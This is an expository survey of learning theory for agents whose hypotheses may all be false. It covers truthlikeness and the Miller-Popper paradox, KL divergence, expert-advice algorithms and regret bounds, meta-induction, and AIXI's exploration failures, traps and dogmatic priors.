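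Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, tries to remove the paradox by accounting for the errors and uncertainties in predictions and observations. A distance that scales errors by their uncertainties, and allows for how the errors vary together, gives the same ranking in both descriptions of the rooms. But someone has to supply the uncertainties, so the distance depends on more than the prediction and the truth.

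Another reply is that some properties are natural and others are artificial. On this view, "rainy" names a real feature of the world and "minnesotan" does not, and fundamental physics provides the best guess about which features are real. But a learner may not know which vocabulary is right. In that case, even learning that it is rainy gives it no clear reason to prefer the theory with one mistake to the theory with two. Defenders answer that evidence about causes can also be evidence about which properties are natural. For an embedded agent, this is one more question on which all its hypotheses might be wrong.

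Tichý denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. He thought a possibility is partly defined by which others lie next to it, so a translation that changes the distances is incorrect. This avoids the contradiction, but it has the awkward consequence that two groups of forecasters could study the same sky and draw what seem to be the same conclusions, with one group close to the truth and the other far from it.

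A third way out is to choose the vocabulary according to the inquirer's interests. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella cares about rain. A grower cares whether the weather is minnesotan if their plants die whenever heat comes without rain, or rain without heat. "Cold, dry and still" gives the grower the right answer and the umbrella carrier the wrong one. This reply gives up Popper's hope for progress that does not depend on anyone's purposes, but it is probably the easiest for an agent to use, because an agent has tasks.

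### KL divergence as a distance

The hypotheses of a Bayesian learner are usually probabilistic, and KL divergence is the usual measure of how far they are from the truth. Its advantages as a measure of truthlikeness are that it is zero only when a hypothesis gives the true probabilities and that Miller's translation does not affect it. Renaming the outcomes, or describing the two rooms by different numbers, does not change the probability of each outcome, so it does not change the divergence.

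But a measure that ignores how outcomes are described must also ignore which outcomes are similar. Suppose two people each give a probability of 0.1 to there being eight planets. One puts the remaining 0.9 on nine planets, and the other puts it on nine billion. Both have a log loss of 2.3 nats.

KL divergence can also be infinite for a small mistake. Suppose a coin lands on its edge once in 10,000 flips and otherwise lands heads or tails equally often. A hypothesis that assigns 0.5 each to heads and tails, and zero to the edge, has an infinite divergence. One that assigns 0.9 to heads but the right probability to the edge has a divergence of about 0.51 nats, so it counts as closer to the truth.

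KL divergence also does not distinguish between theories that make the same forecasts. In Tycho Brahe's astronomy the Sun circles a fixed Earth, and in Copernicus's the Earth circles the Sun, but the two systems can predict the same positions of the planets in the sky. If those positions are all the data, the two systems have equal divergences. KL divergence is therefore better understood as a measure of how poorly a theory predicts particular observations under log loss than as a general measure of closeness to the truth.

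An obvious remedy is a score that gives credit for near misses, but this can conflict with another requirement, called propriety. A score is proper if people can never expect, based on their own probabilities, to score better by holding different ones. Suppose that someone gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to there being seven, eight and nine planets, and that the penalty is the average distance, weighted by probability, between these numbers and the true one. Based on their own probabilities, their expected penalty is 0.96. It would fall to 0.8 if they became certain of eight, so they could expect to score better by becoming certain without any new evidence.

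Oddie argued in 2019 that, under weak assumptions, no proper score can also reward closeness to the truth in the way a theory of truthlikeness requires. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, defends a unified approach against him. Whether the two requirements conflict depends on which shifts of probability a score must reward. The ranked probability score, a proper score that weather forecasters use for ordered outcomes, improves when probability moves closer to the truth on the same side. It does not always improve when probability moves from a distant outcome on one side to a nearer one on the other.

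### The probability of a false model

Statisticians often give a prior probability, say 0.6, to a model they know is false. If that probability is their degree of belief that the model is true, it should be zero. The philosopher Olav Vassend calls this the interpretive problem.

Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, first considers whether a model's probability, say 0.6, could be a degree of belief that the model is approximately true. He finds this hard to square with Bayesianism. One difficulty is that several models can be approximately true together. For a fair coin, models that put the chance of heads at 0.49 and 0.51 might both qualify, and their probabilities could then sum to more than one. Vassend instead proposes that 0.6 is the degree of belief that the model is the closest to the truth of those under consideration. Barring ties, exactly one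 model is the closest, so the probabilities sum to one.

Bayes' rule, as statisticians normally apply it, does not calculate this degree of belief, because it uses the forecasts a model makes on the assumption that the model is true. If the 0.7 hypothesis is only closer to the truth than the 0.3 hypothesis, the true rate could be anything above 0.5. Suppose that all rates are equally likely beforehand, and that 5,050 of 10,000 flips are 1s. The probability that the 0.7 hypothesis is the closer one is then about 84%. The two-hypothesis learner is practically certain of the 0.7 hypothesis, which is far too high a degree of belief that it is the closer one.

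Jan Sprenger's suppositional reading avoids this problem. He treats all the probabilities in a Bayesian analysis as conditional on an overarching model. A prior of 0.6 for a hypothesis is how strongly someone would believe it, supposing that the class contains the truth. Under that supposition, Bayes' rule is exactly right. If the rate had to be 0.3 or 0.7, 5,050 1s would justify near-certainty in 0.7.

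The objection is that everyone involved knows the supposition is false, so it is unclear why its consequences should guide action. Being nearly certain of a coin's rate, on the supposition that it has one of two rates, is no reason to pay 0.6 for a ticket on the coin when it may have neither. Anyone who acts on such a probability needs a separate reason to think that the class of hypotheses is good enough for the decision.

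*Nonstandard Bayesianism*, also by Vassend, argues that the two readings are in an important sense equivalent, and that on both, practical considerations partly determine what a probability means and whether it is rational. Niiniluoto (2021) replies that the idea is basically correct but the technical details need correction. On either reading, the number 0.6 has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the models are for.

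### Degrees of truth

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes a more radical change. He objects to treating ideal reasoning as a matter of propositions that are either true or false. He thinks there should also be degrees of truth in between, and that people should reason in terms of models instead of propositions.

One critic replied that degrees of truth do not help with the examples that seem to require them. Someone who asks whether there is water in the fridge usually means drinkable water in a container, and a Bayesian can treat the intended meaning as another unknown. Ngo later wrote that he regretted starting with intermediate truth-values, because most formal accounts of them seemed useless. He still thought that anyone who reasons with models will find it hard to avoid assigning those models something like degrees of truth.

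Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Supplement to Truthlikeness*, distinguish probability, which is about seeming to be true, from truthlikeness, which is about being similar to the truth. This distinction suggests why degrees of truth can't replace degrees of belief. A learner may be unsure whether a model is nearly right or badly wrong, and a single degree of truth cannot express that doubt. The learner could assign a probability to each degree of closeness, but it would need an exact definition of closeness before observations could change those probabilities.

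### Choosing a distance

Even for a single probability, two reasonable distance measures can rank two estimates differently. Suppose a machine part fails 1% of the time, and one model puts the rate at 0.01% and another at 5%. The first is closer in percentage points, with an error of 0.99 against 4, but the second is closer in KL divergence, at 0.025 nats against 0.036. This is because KL divergence heavily penalizes the first model for giving failures such a low probability.

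The appropriate distance depends on the task. Someone ordering spare parts may care most about the error in the expected number of failures. Over 10,000 parts, the first model predicts 99 too few failures and the second predicts 400 too many. For a gambler who at every bet divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities their model assigns, KL divergence is exactly the growth rate lost by using the wrong model.

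"Believe the closest hypothesis" is therefore an incomplete standard for a learner whose hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth. The learner also needs a measure of distance and a purpose that justifies it. The dominance inequality measures distance by log loss, which suits an agent whose purpose is to minimize that loss when predicting its next observation. For an agent with other purposes, the hypothesis closest in KL divergence may lead to a worse action than a more distant one would.

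## Low regret without a true hypothesis, from 1988

From 1988, computer scientists built a theory of forecasting called prediction with expert advice. It doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, and the learner can measure loss in whatever way suits its task. An expert is anything that gives a forecast in every round, such as a person, a program, or a fixed rule like "always predict rain". The learner sees the experts' forecasts, makes its own, and then sees the outcome. It aims for low regret relative to the best expert in hindsight.

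Alfredo DeSantis, George Markowsky and Mark Wegman studied log loss in this way in 1988. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth followed in 1989 with a weighted vote for yes-or-no predictions, and in 1990 Vladimir Vovk introduced a method for many kinds of loss. In 1997 Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire adapted the weighted vote to choices among actions. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) analyses the worst case and assumes nothing about the process that generates the data.

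### Exponential weights

Copying whichever expert has done best so far can fail badly. Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the learner must answer 0 or 1, with each wrong prediction adding 1 to the loss. An adversary who knows the learner's rule can make every answer wrong, so the learner loses 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. The better expert is right at least half the time, so it loses at most 5,000. The same can happen to any rule that commits to one answer without randomising. The learner can avoid this by hedging, or averaging the experts' forecasts.

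The exponential-weights algorithm does this for N experts whose losses lie between 0 and 1:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1, and choose a positive number η, the learning rate.
2. In each round, forecast the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.
3. After the outcome, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss in that round), then start the next round.

For example, suppose two experts give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and it rains. If the loss is the distance from the outcome, they lose 0.1 and 0.8. With η = 1, their weights become 0.905 and 0.449, so the first expert has 67% of the total weight in the next round.

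After T rounds, the learner's regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. A small η makes the first term large because the learner reacts slowly, and a large η makes the second term large because it overreacts. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 186, or 0.019 per round.

*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) gives the proof in a few lines. It tracks the total weight of all the experts, which starts at N and is never less than the weight of the best expert, e^(−η × its total loss). In each round, the total shrinks to at most e^(−ηa + η²/8) times its previous value, where a is the weighted average of the experts' losses in that round. The average losses can therefore be high overall only if the best expert also loses heavily. Combining the upper and lower limits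 on the total weight gives the bound on the sum of the average losses.

The last step requires a convex loss, meaning that the loss of an averaged forecast is never more than the average of the individual forecasts' losses. A learner that can't average its options, such as a driver choosing between two roads, can pick an expert at random with probability proportional to the expert's weight. The bound then holds for the expected loss.

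A learner that does not know T in advance can lower η over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N) for this version, which is about 263 in the same example.

For log loss, exponential weights with η = 1 are Bayes' rule, because multiplying a weight by e^(−log loss) is the same as multiplying it by the probability that the expert gave to the outcome. The dominance inequality then limits the regret to ln N however large T is, or 6.9 nats for 1,000 experts. Vovk's method also achieves a fixed limit for squared error.

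No method can do so for absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a fair coin decides the outcomes, and the experts are again "always 0" and "always 1". Whatever the learner forecasts, its expected loss over 10,000 flips is 5,000. But one expert usually gets lucky, so the expected loss of whichever expert does better is about 4,960. The expected regret is therefore about 40, and it grows with the square root of T.

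The choice of loss can matter a lot to an agent that acts. The two-hypothesis learner lost close to 1,000 by buying tickets at 0.6 over 10,000 flips of a fair coin, despite its low regret in log loss. Suppose it instead measures loss in money and runs exponential weights over three strategies: always buy the ticket on 1, always buy the ticket on 0, and buy nothing. Each flip results in anything from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 0.6, so the bound applies, and the expected regret is at most √(5,000 × ln 3), or about 74. Since buying nothing never loses money, the learner's expected loss is also at most about 74, even though it has no hypothesis about the coin.

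### Schurz's defence of induction

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that any attempt to justify induction, which infers that past patterns will continue, must assume what it sets out to prove. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach replied that induction might still be optimal, meaning that it succeeds if any method does. But a clairvoyant might predict perfectly in a world with no stable frequencies for induction to find.

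The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has defended a repaired version since 2008. His reasoner applies induction to the track records of prediction methods, using exponential weights or a similar scheme. If a clairvoyant is consistently right, the reasoner soon gives the clairvoyant almost all the weight. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, counts a method as accessible if the reasoner can see its predictions, even without understanding how it works. With m accessible methods, the reasoner's average loss after n rounds is at most 1.77 × √(ln m / n) higher than the best method's, whatever the world is like.

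The second step of Schurz's argument is empirical. Scientific methods have so far predicted better than guesswork or clairvoyance, so a reasoner who weights methods by their records should now follow science. He thinks this avoids Hume's circle because the mathematics has already justified the use of track records.

This makes a good case for low regret as the standard of rational belief for a bounded reasoner. No method can guarantee success in every possible world, but a reasoner can guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the best method available to it. On this view, it is unreasonable to also require its beliefs to converge to the truth, because that depends on whether the world suits its methods.

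Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, concludes that the argument "comes remarkably close to its grand aim", but has three reservations. The first is that the argument requires science to have beaten its rivals by a wide margin. If science has 100 times the weight of each of 1,000 rivals, it has only 9% of the total, and the rivals can together outweigh it. Second, he thinks the argument justifies following science only for now, since a rival may do better later. Schurz accepts that the justification depends on present evidence, but replies that the same is true of any scientific theory. Sterkenburg's third reservation is about which methods to compare.

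Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, raises a related problem about a method that has agreed with science in every prediction so far but will predict the opposite from tomorrow. Its record is as good as that of science, so if the two started with equal weights, they still have equal weights today. The reasoner could have given the odd method less weight at the start, but not because of its track record. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, also doubts that a justification for trusting track records carries over to induction about events. These criticisms don't affect the regret bound, but they show how much Schurz's conclusion depends on which methods are on the list and on their initial weights.

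Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a second guarantee of this kind in 1998. They showed that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the method but not the random draws. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, because someone who gives rain a 50% chance every day is calibrated in a place where it rains every other day.

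Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that low regret also doesn't guarantee convergence when one of the experts converges. Suppose that, starting from round 2, Anna gives the actual outcome a probability of 1 − 1/t in round t. Bob gives it a probability of 1, except in rounds 4, 16, 64 and so on, when he gives it 0.5. After a million rounds, Anna's total log loss is 13.8 nats and Bob's is 6.2. An equal mixture of the two now favours Bob by about 2,000 to 1, so it too will forecast about 0.5 in the rare rounds when he does. The mixture's forecasts therefore never converge to the truth, although Anna's do. A defender of low regret would say that the mixture should favour Bob, because he has lost less.

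### When every expert is bad

Low regret is worth little if every expert is bad, as the two-hypothesis learner showed. Measuring loss in money does not help if the list of experts leaves out the strategy of buying nothing. Schurz acknowledges that in some worlds an optimal method may only be the best of several bad ones.

Adding experts raises the regret bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from 1,000 experts to a million raises it from 186 to 263 over 10,000 rounds, but the learner then has to run a thousand times as many experts.

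New methods may also appear over time. In a follow-up with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz needs a guarantee that still holds when the list expands. Schurz's reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), provides one for lists that grow more slowly than exponentially. The limit makes sense because, with 2^T experts by round T, ln N is 0.693 × T and the bound is about 0.59 × T, so the regret per round need not shrink.

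### Ryabko's uncountable class

The regret bound also does not extend to some infinite classes of experts. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) constructs a class so large that every Bayesian mixture of its members does strictly worse, even in the long run, than a forecaster who ignores them.

The data in his example can contain the symbols 0, 1 and 2. There is one expert for each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which the frequency of 1s settles, reasonably fast, at one fixed value, say 30%. As long as the data match its sequence, the expert assigns probability 0.3 to a 1 and 0.7 to a 0. After the first mismatch, it assigns probability 1 to a 2 at every later step.

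If the data are one of these sequences, the expert for that sequence loses about 0.611 nats per symbol, and so does a forecaster who ignores the experts and always assigns probability 0.3 to a 1. Ryabko mixes this forecaster with two others that cover data containing 2s. The mixture's regret per symbol relative to every expert shrinks to zero on any data.

A Bayesian mixture of the experts does much worse, because at every step some experts have just had their first mismatch and now predict a 2. Suppose the prior spreads its weight over the sequences as flips of a 30% coin would. Whenever a 1 appears, 70% of the remaining weight belongs to experts whose sequences had a 0 there, so the mixture gives a probability of 0.7 to a 2 coming next, but a 2 never comes. The mixture's average loss is 1.222 nats per symbol, twice that of the right expert and worse than the 1.099 nats from giving each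 of the three symbols a probability of one third. No other prior does better in the long run, averaged over these sequences.

This can happen only if the class is uncountable. In a countable class, every expert can have a positive weight, so the dominance inequality applies. Ryabko's example therefore doesn't apply to an agent whose experts are all computer programs. But it does undermine the general claim that a Bayesian who can't include the truth will at least match the best of the available hypotheses. For an uncountable class, that claim needs a separate proof.

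Ryabko recommends making the class large enough to contain the process that generates the data, even if the learner's average loss then cannot go to zero. If it does contain that process, some Bayesian mixture comes within about 8 log₂ n bits of any other forecaster after n observations, plus smaller terms. For 10,000 observations, 8 log₂ n is about 106 bits, or 74 nats.

An embedded agent can't describe the whole process in detail, but Ryabko's proposal doesn't require it to. A model can specify what happens after a price drop, for example, and allow any sequence at all other times, much as the partial hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism do. The agent can include the truth this way, but it learns nothing about the parts it has left open.

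### Tit-for-tat

Ordinary regret compares the learner with experts who face the same outcomes. This comparison is fair if what the learner does doesn't affect the outcomes, as with a coin or the weather, but it can be seriously misleading if it does.

Suppose a learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent. In each round, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

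A learner who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the next 99, for a total of 104. The regret calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed at one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Against those moves, always cooperating would have earned only 3, so the learner has no regret. But a learner who always cooperated would have earned 300, because tit-for-tat would have cooperated too.

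| Strategy over 100 rounds | Actual earnings | Earnings of the best fixed action against the same moves | Ordinary regret | Shortfall from the best fixed action when tit-for-tat responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 | 0 |

Ordinary regret is lower for the worse of the two strategies. Exponential weights over the two actions would also learn to defect, because defecting earns more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the opponent does. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts to the learner.

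Forecasts can have the same problem if people act on them. Suppose a forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, and the announcement causes a run that makes it fail. The forecaster has low regret relative to less pessimistic experts because their forecasts are scored against that failure, even though the bank might have survived if the forecaster had announced something else.

### Policy regret

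Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different comparison, called policy regret. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss it would have had by following the best alternative from the start, with the world responding to that alternative. In the table, it is the shortfall in the last column. Without this change, they observe, an algorithm can achieve low regret by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". For instance, it could keep choosing an action that causes every option to have the maximum loss in the next round.

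Policy regret is a better measure of what the learner has lost, but no learner can keep it low against every possible opponent. Any learner has some action that it takes first with a positive probability p. Suppose there is no loss in the first round, but if the learner takes that action first, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. If it takes any other action first, it loses nothing. Its expected loss over T rounds is then p × (T − 1), while always choosing some other action would have led to no loss. With two actions, the learner must take one of them first with a probability of at least 0.5, so over 10,000 rounds its expected policy regret can be about 5,000. Its ordinary regret is zero, because within each round all its actions lead to the same loss. The learner has no way to recognise this trap before its first move.

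Arora and colleagues also prove a positive result for opponents who respond only to a fixed number of recent moves. The learner divides the rounds into blocks, repeats one action throughout each block, and gives an ordinary low-regret algorithm only the block's average loss. If the blocks are long enough, earlier blocks have little effect on that average. Against tit-for-tat with blocks of ten rounds, a block of cooperation earns 27 or 30 and a block of defection earns 10 or 14, depending on the previous block, so the same kind of algorithm that learned to defect round by round learns to cooperate.

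For a fixed set of actions, this method's policy regret grows at most on the order of T^(2/3), so the regret per round still goes to zero. But the method assumes that the effects of every action wear off after a fixed number of rounds, and many actions in the physical world have permanent effects. Prediction with expert advice had seemed to make such assumptions about the world unnecessary.

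## Universal agents and traps, 2000 to 2021

A trap is a situation that an agent enters by taking some action and from which it cannot recover the lost value. For example, an opponent who punishes one particular first move forever has set a trap. Traps are hardest to avoid for an agent that has to learn how its world works by acting in it. The best-studied agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

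### AIXI

AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. At every step it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, here between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards as output. As in the Solomonoff prior, shorter programs have more weight. AIXI discards every program that disagrees with what has happened so far, and then looks for the plan with the highest score:

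score of a plan = Σ 2^(−length of q in bits) × (total reward the plan would earn if q were the world)

The sum runs over all the remaining programs q. A plan specifies what to do after every possible series of observations, so it can include trying something to learn from the result. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens, and recalculates. No computer can run it, so researchers treat it as an ideal to analyse and approximate.

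Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to AIXI's forecasts if a computable process produces the observations and rewards. But it covers only the consequences of the actions AIXI takes, and to choose well, an agent also needs accurate forecasts for the actions it does not take. Suppose a left lever always pays 0.5 and a right lever pays 1. An agent that only pulls the left lever soon forecasts its rewards perfectly, but it never learns that the right lever pays more. Hutter recognised this problem in the same paper.

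He gave another example in which learning to act takes far longer than learning to predict. Suppose an agent must find a 20-bit password, and it earns a reward of 1 for the right password and 0 for any other. There are 1,048,576 possibilities, and each failure rules out only one, so whatever order the agent guesses in, some password takes over a million failures to find. By contrast, a Solomonoff predictor makes at most about 20 errors on a sequence that a 20-bit program generates.

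### Heaven and hell

The agent does eventually find the password, but in Hutter's other example, only its first action affects its reward. In one environment, going left at the first step leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and going right leads to no reward ever. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped.

| First action | Reward over 10,000 steps in the first environment | In the second environment | Largest regret |
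|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Right | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5,000 on average | 5,000 on average | 5,000 |

Regret here is policy regret. For every policy, the expected regrets in the two environments add up to 10,000, so they can't both be below 5,000. If the program for the first environment is two bits shorter, AIXI gives that environment four times the weight of the second and goes left, which earns it nothing in the second environment.

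Here the hypothesis class contains the true environment, and the agent identifies it with certainty after the first reward, as fast as any agent could. All its later forecasts are correct. It may still have lost everything, even though it meets both the best-in-class and the truth-tracking standards of belief.

Hutter therefore proposed a more lenient standard, which compares each of the agent's choices with the best choice in its current situation, even if its own earlier mistakes led there. Going the wrong way counts as a single error instead of 10,000 lost rewards, which he thought fairer to an agent that had no way to know better. He claimed that by this standard AIXI would learn every relevant problem, meaning that its share of wrong choices would go to zero.

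### AIXI stops exploring

Orseau (2010) disproved the claim in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, showing that AIXI can remain suboptimal because it can stop exploring too soon. The paper extended the result to any fixed prior.

Later work usually discounts future rewards so that the total stays finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. The value of a policy is the discounted average of its rewards, so a policy that earns 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5.

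Suppose again that the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and that the agent assigns 5% probability to the right lever always giving 1 and 95% to it always giving 0. Trying the right lever is worth 1 if it gives 1. If it gives 0, the agent gets nothing for one step and 0.5 per step afterwards, which is worth 0.45. The expected value of trying is therefore 0.4775, less than the 0.5 from never trying, so an agent that maximises expected value never pulls the right lever. If that lever does give 1, the agent loses half the available reward forever. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, likewise observe that Bayesian agents can fail even with finitely many hypotheses, all with positive weight. They propose optimistic agents instead, which roughly plan for the most favourable environment that the data still allow.

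In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) work out a case in which the agent explores at first. The right lever may start to pay 1 at some unknown step. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the lever never paying, 1/4 to it paying from the start, 1/12 to it starting one step later, 1/24 to two steps later, and so on. Trying the lever immediately has a value of 0.5875, so exploring is worthwhile. But if the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will ever pay falls to 1/103. Trying again then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent never does, and it will not find out if the lever starts to pay at step 1,000.

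The agent has not obviously made a mistake in either case, because by its own probabilities more exploration would lower its expected reward. Orseau's result rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the true environment is.

### Which guarantees are possible

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any agent could be asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of its policy converges to the value of the best policy from the agent's current situation. In the strong form, the gap between the two values goes to zero. In the weak form, only the average gap over the agent's life so far must go to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

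"Asymptotically Optimal Agents" (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Suppose that "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, going down three times in a row reduces the agent's value from 0.5 to at most 0.365, so a strongly optimal agent must never do this after some step T. A second environment is identical, except that going down three times in a row after step T unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent sees the same rewards in both environments, so it acts the same way and never unlocks the higher reward. Its value in the second environment is therefore at most 0.5, while the best policy has a value of 0.729.

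An agent can achieve the weak form for some discount functions, including a constant factor such as 0.9. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all the deterministic computable environments and usually acts as if the first one that fits its observations were true. At each step t, it has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. The bursts must keep getting longer because some rewards appear only after a long series of the right actions. On average, the agent explores for about 50 of its first 10,000 steps and about 100 of its first million.

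Some more far-sighted agents can't achieve even the weak form. If an agent weights the reward at step k by 1/(k(k + 1)), then at any age half of the remaining weight lies beyond twice that age. To find out whether a course of action that sacrifices reward at first yields more in the end, the agent might have to follow it for as long as the agent has already lived. If the agent does this repeatedly, the average gap doesn't go to zero.

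A deterministic agent that a computer can run also fails, because an environment can run the agent's program and give a reward of 1 only for an action the agent does not choose, much as in Putnam's recipe. Lattimore and Hutter note that the world is not usually so hostile, but that an environment containing another learner could lead to an arms race in complexity.

An agent stuck in a trap still satisfies both forms of asymptotic optimality. In the heaven-and-hell example, every policy has a value of 0 once the agent has gone the wrong way, so the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps. Asymptotic optimality was meant to allow for mistakes that no agent could have foreseen, but it also covers those that a more careful agent would have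 avoided.

### Dogmatic priors

AIXI still had the guarantee that Hutter proved in 2002. It is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy has this property, so it excludes nothing. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. Some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever for the given policy's action at the first such point, and 0 forever for any other action. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

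Leike and Hutter's other main result is that a bad choice of programming language for the prior can be disastrous for AIXI. With the Solomonoff prior, this choice changes the bounds on prediction error only by a constant. But for almost any policy that a computer can run, there is a prior, which they call dogmatic, that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as its expected value stays above a chosen threshold.

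Suppose that an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right, for a value of about 1/3. The dogmatic prior mixes two hypotheses:

1. The first, with a weight of 1/11, is an ordinary mixture over all computable environments.
2. The second, with a weight of 10/11, makes the same forecasts as the first while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.

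While the agent follows the policy, the two hypotheses make identical forecasts, so Bayes' rule never changes their weights. Departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 1/11, because the agent expects to earn nothing under the second hypothesis and can earn at most 1 per step under the first. The agent therefore predicts badly forever, although tossing a coin would get half the bits right. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this, because the possible loss of later rewards doesn't affect its choice.

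The same prior would do little harm to a pure forecaster. By the dominance inequality, it adds at most ln 11, or 2.4 nats, to the total log loss of the ordinary mixture. An agent that the prior deters from acting never sees the evidence that would correct its beliefs, whereas a pure forecaster sees every outcome whatever it believes.

Leike and Hutter give a second example, a prior under which all actions look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a third, a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

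A defender of AIXI can reply that no sensible designer would choose these priors. Leike and Hutter agree that the priors are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a natural choice of universal computer from how easily such computers simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. A prior can also be harmful without being strange. The agent that never tries the lever gives a 5% probability that it works, which is not dogmatic.

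### Agents that explore more

One way to reduce this dependence on the prior is to make the agent explore more than it would if it maximised its own expected value. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, analysed a method that William Thompson had proposed in 1933 for much simpler problems. The agent picks one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its posterior weights, and acts as if that environment were the true one. It does this for long enough to cover most of the total discount weight on future rewards, measured from when it picked, and then picks again.

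With two levers and a 5% weight on the hypothesis that the right one works, the agent picks that hypothesis about once in twenty draws, pulls the lever, and learns whether it works. More generally, if the truth is in the class, its posterior weight does not go to zero, so the agent keeps picking it and learns what the best policy would earn. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value goes to zero for any countable class that contains the truth. They also prove that regret per step goes to zero, but only with the additional assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes, and the heaven-and-hell example shows why they need that assumption.

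Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieved strong asymptotic optimality with an agent called Inq, short for inquisitive reinforcement learner. Lattimore and Hutter had ruled this out only for deterministic agents. A randomising agent can let its probability of exploring go to zero, for instance as 1/t, and still explore infinitely often.

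Inq considers exploratory plans, called expeditions, that last one step, two steps, and so on. For each length, it finds the expedition that it expects to change its beliefs most, as measured by KL divergence. Its probability of following that expedition is proportional to the expected change, up to a limit that is lower for longer expeditions. Inq's prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so its exploration eventually dies away. By then, its forecasts over any fixed number of steps are accurate for every course of action, including those it doesn't take. AIXI's forecasts need not be accurate for actions it doesn't take. The proof assumes that the truth is in the class and that the agent does not become more and more far-sighted over time.

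The guarantee applies only to the distant future. Inq decides again at each step whether to continue an expedition. For a ten-step expedition, the probability that it continues is at most 1 in 1,100 each time, so the chance that it does so ten times in a row is below 1 in 10^30.

### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that asymptotic optimality is dangerous. Suppose a robot often passes the top of a staircase, where driving forward for three steps carries at least a 1% chance of falling and destroying itself. If the robot is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, it will drive forward there infinitely often, as long as the staircase remains within reach.

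The proof uses an invented environment that is identical to the real one until the robot has driven forward at the staircase a thousand times. From then on, every reward is the maximum. This environment is computable, so the guarantee has to cover it. If the robot stopped after 999 tries, it would see and do the same things in both environments. But in the invented one, one more try would always be worth the maximum, and the robot's value would stay below that. The guarantee rules this out, so the robot must try a thousandth time, and the same argument applies to any other number. Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything Lemma, and it holds for any computable course of action in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

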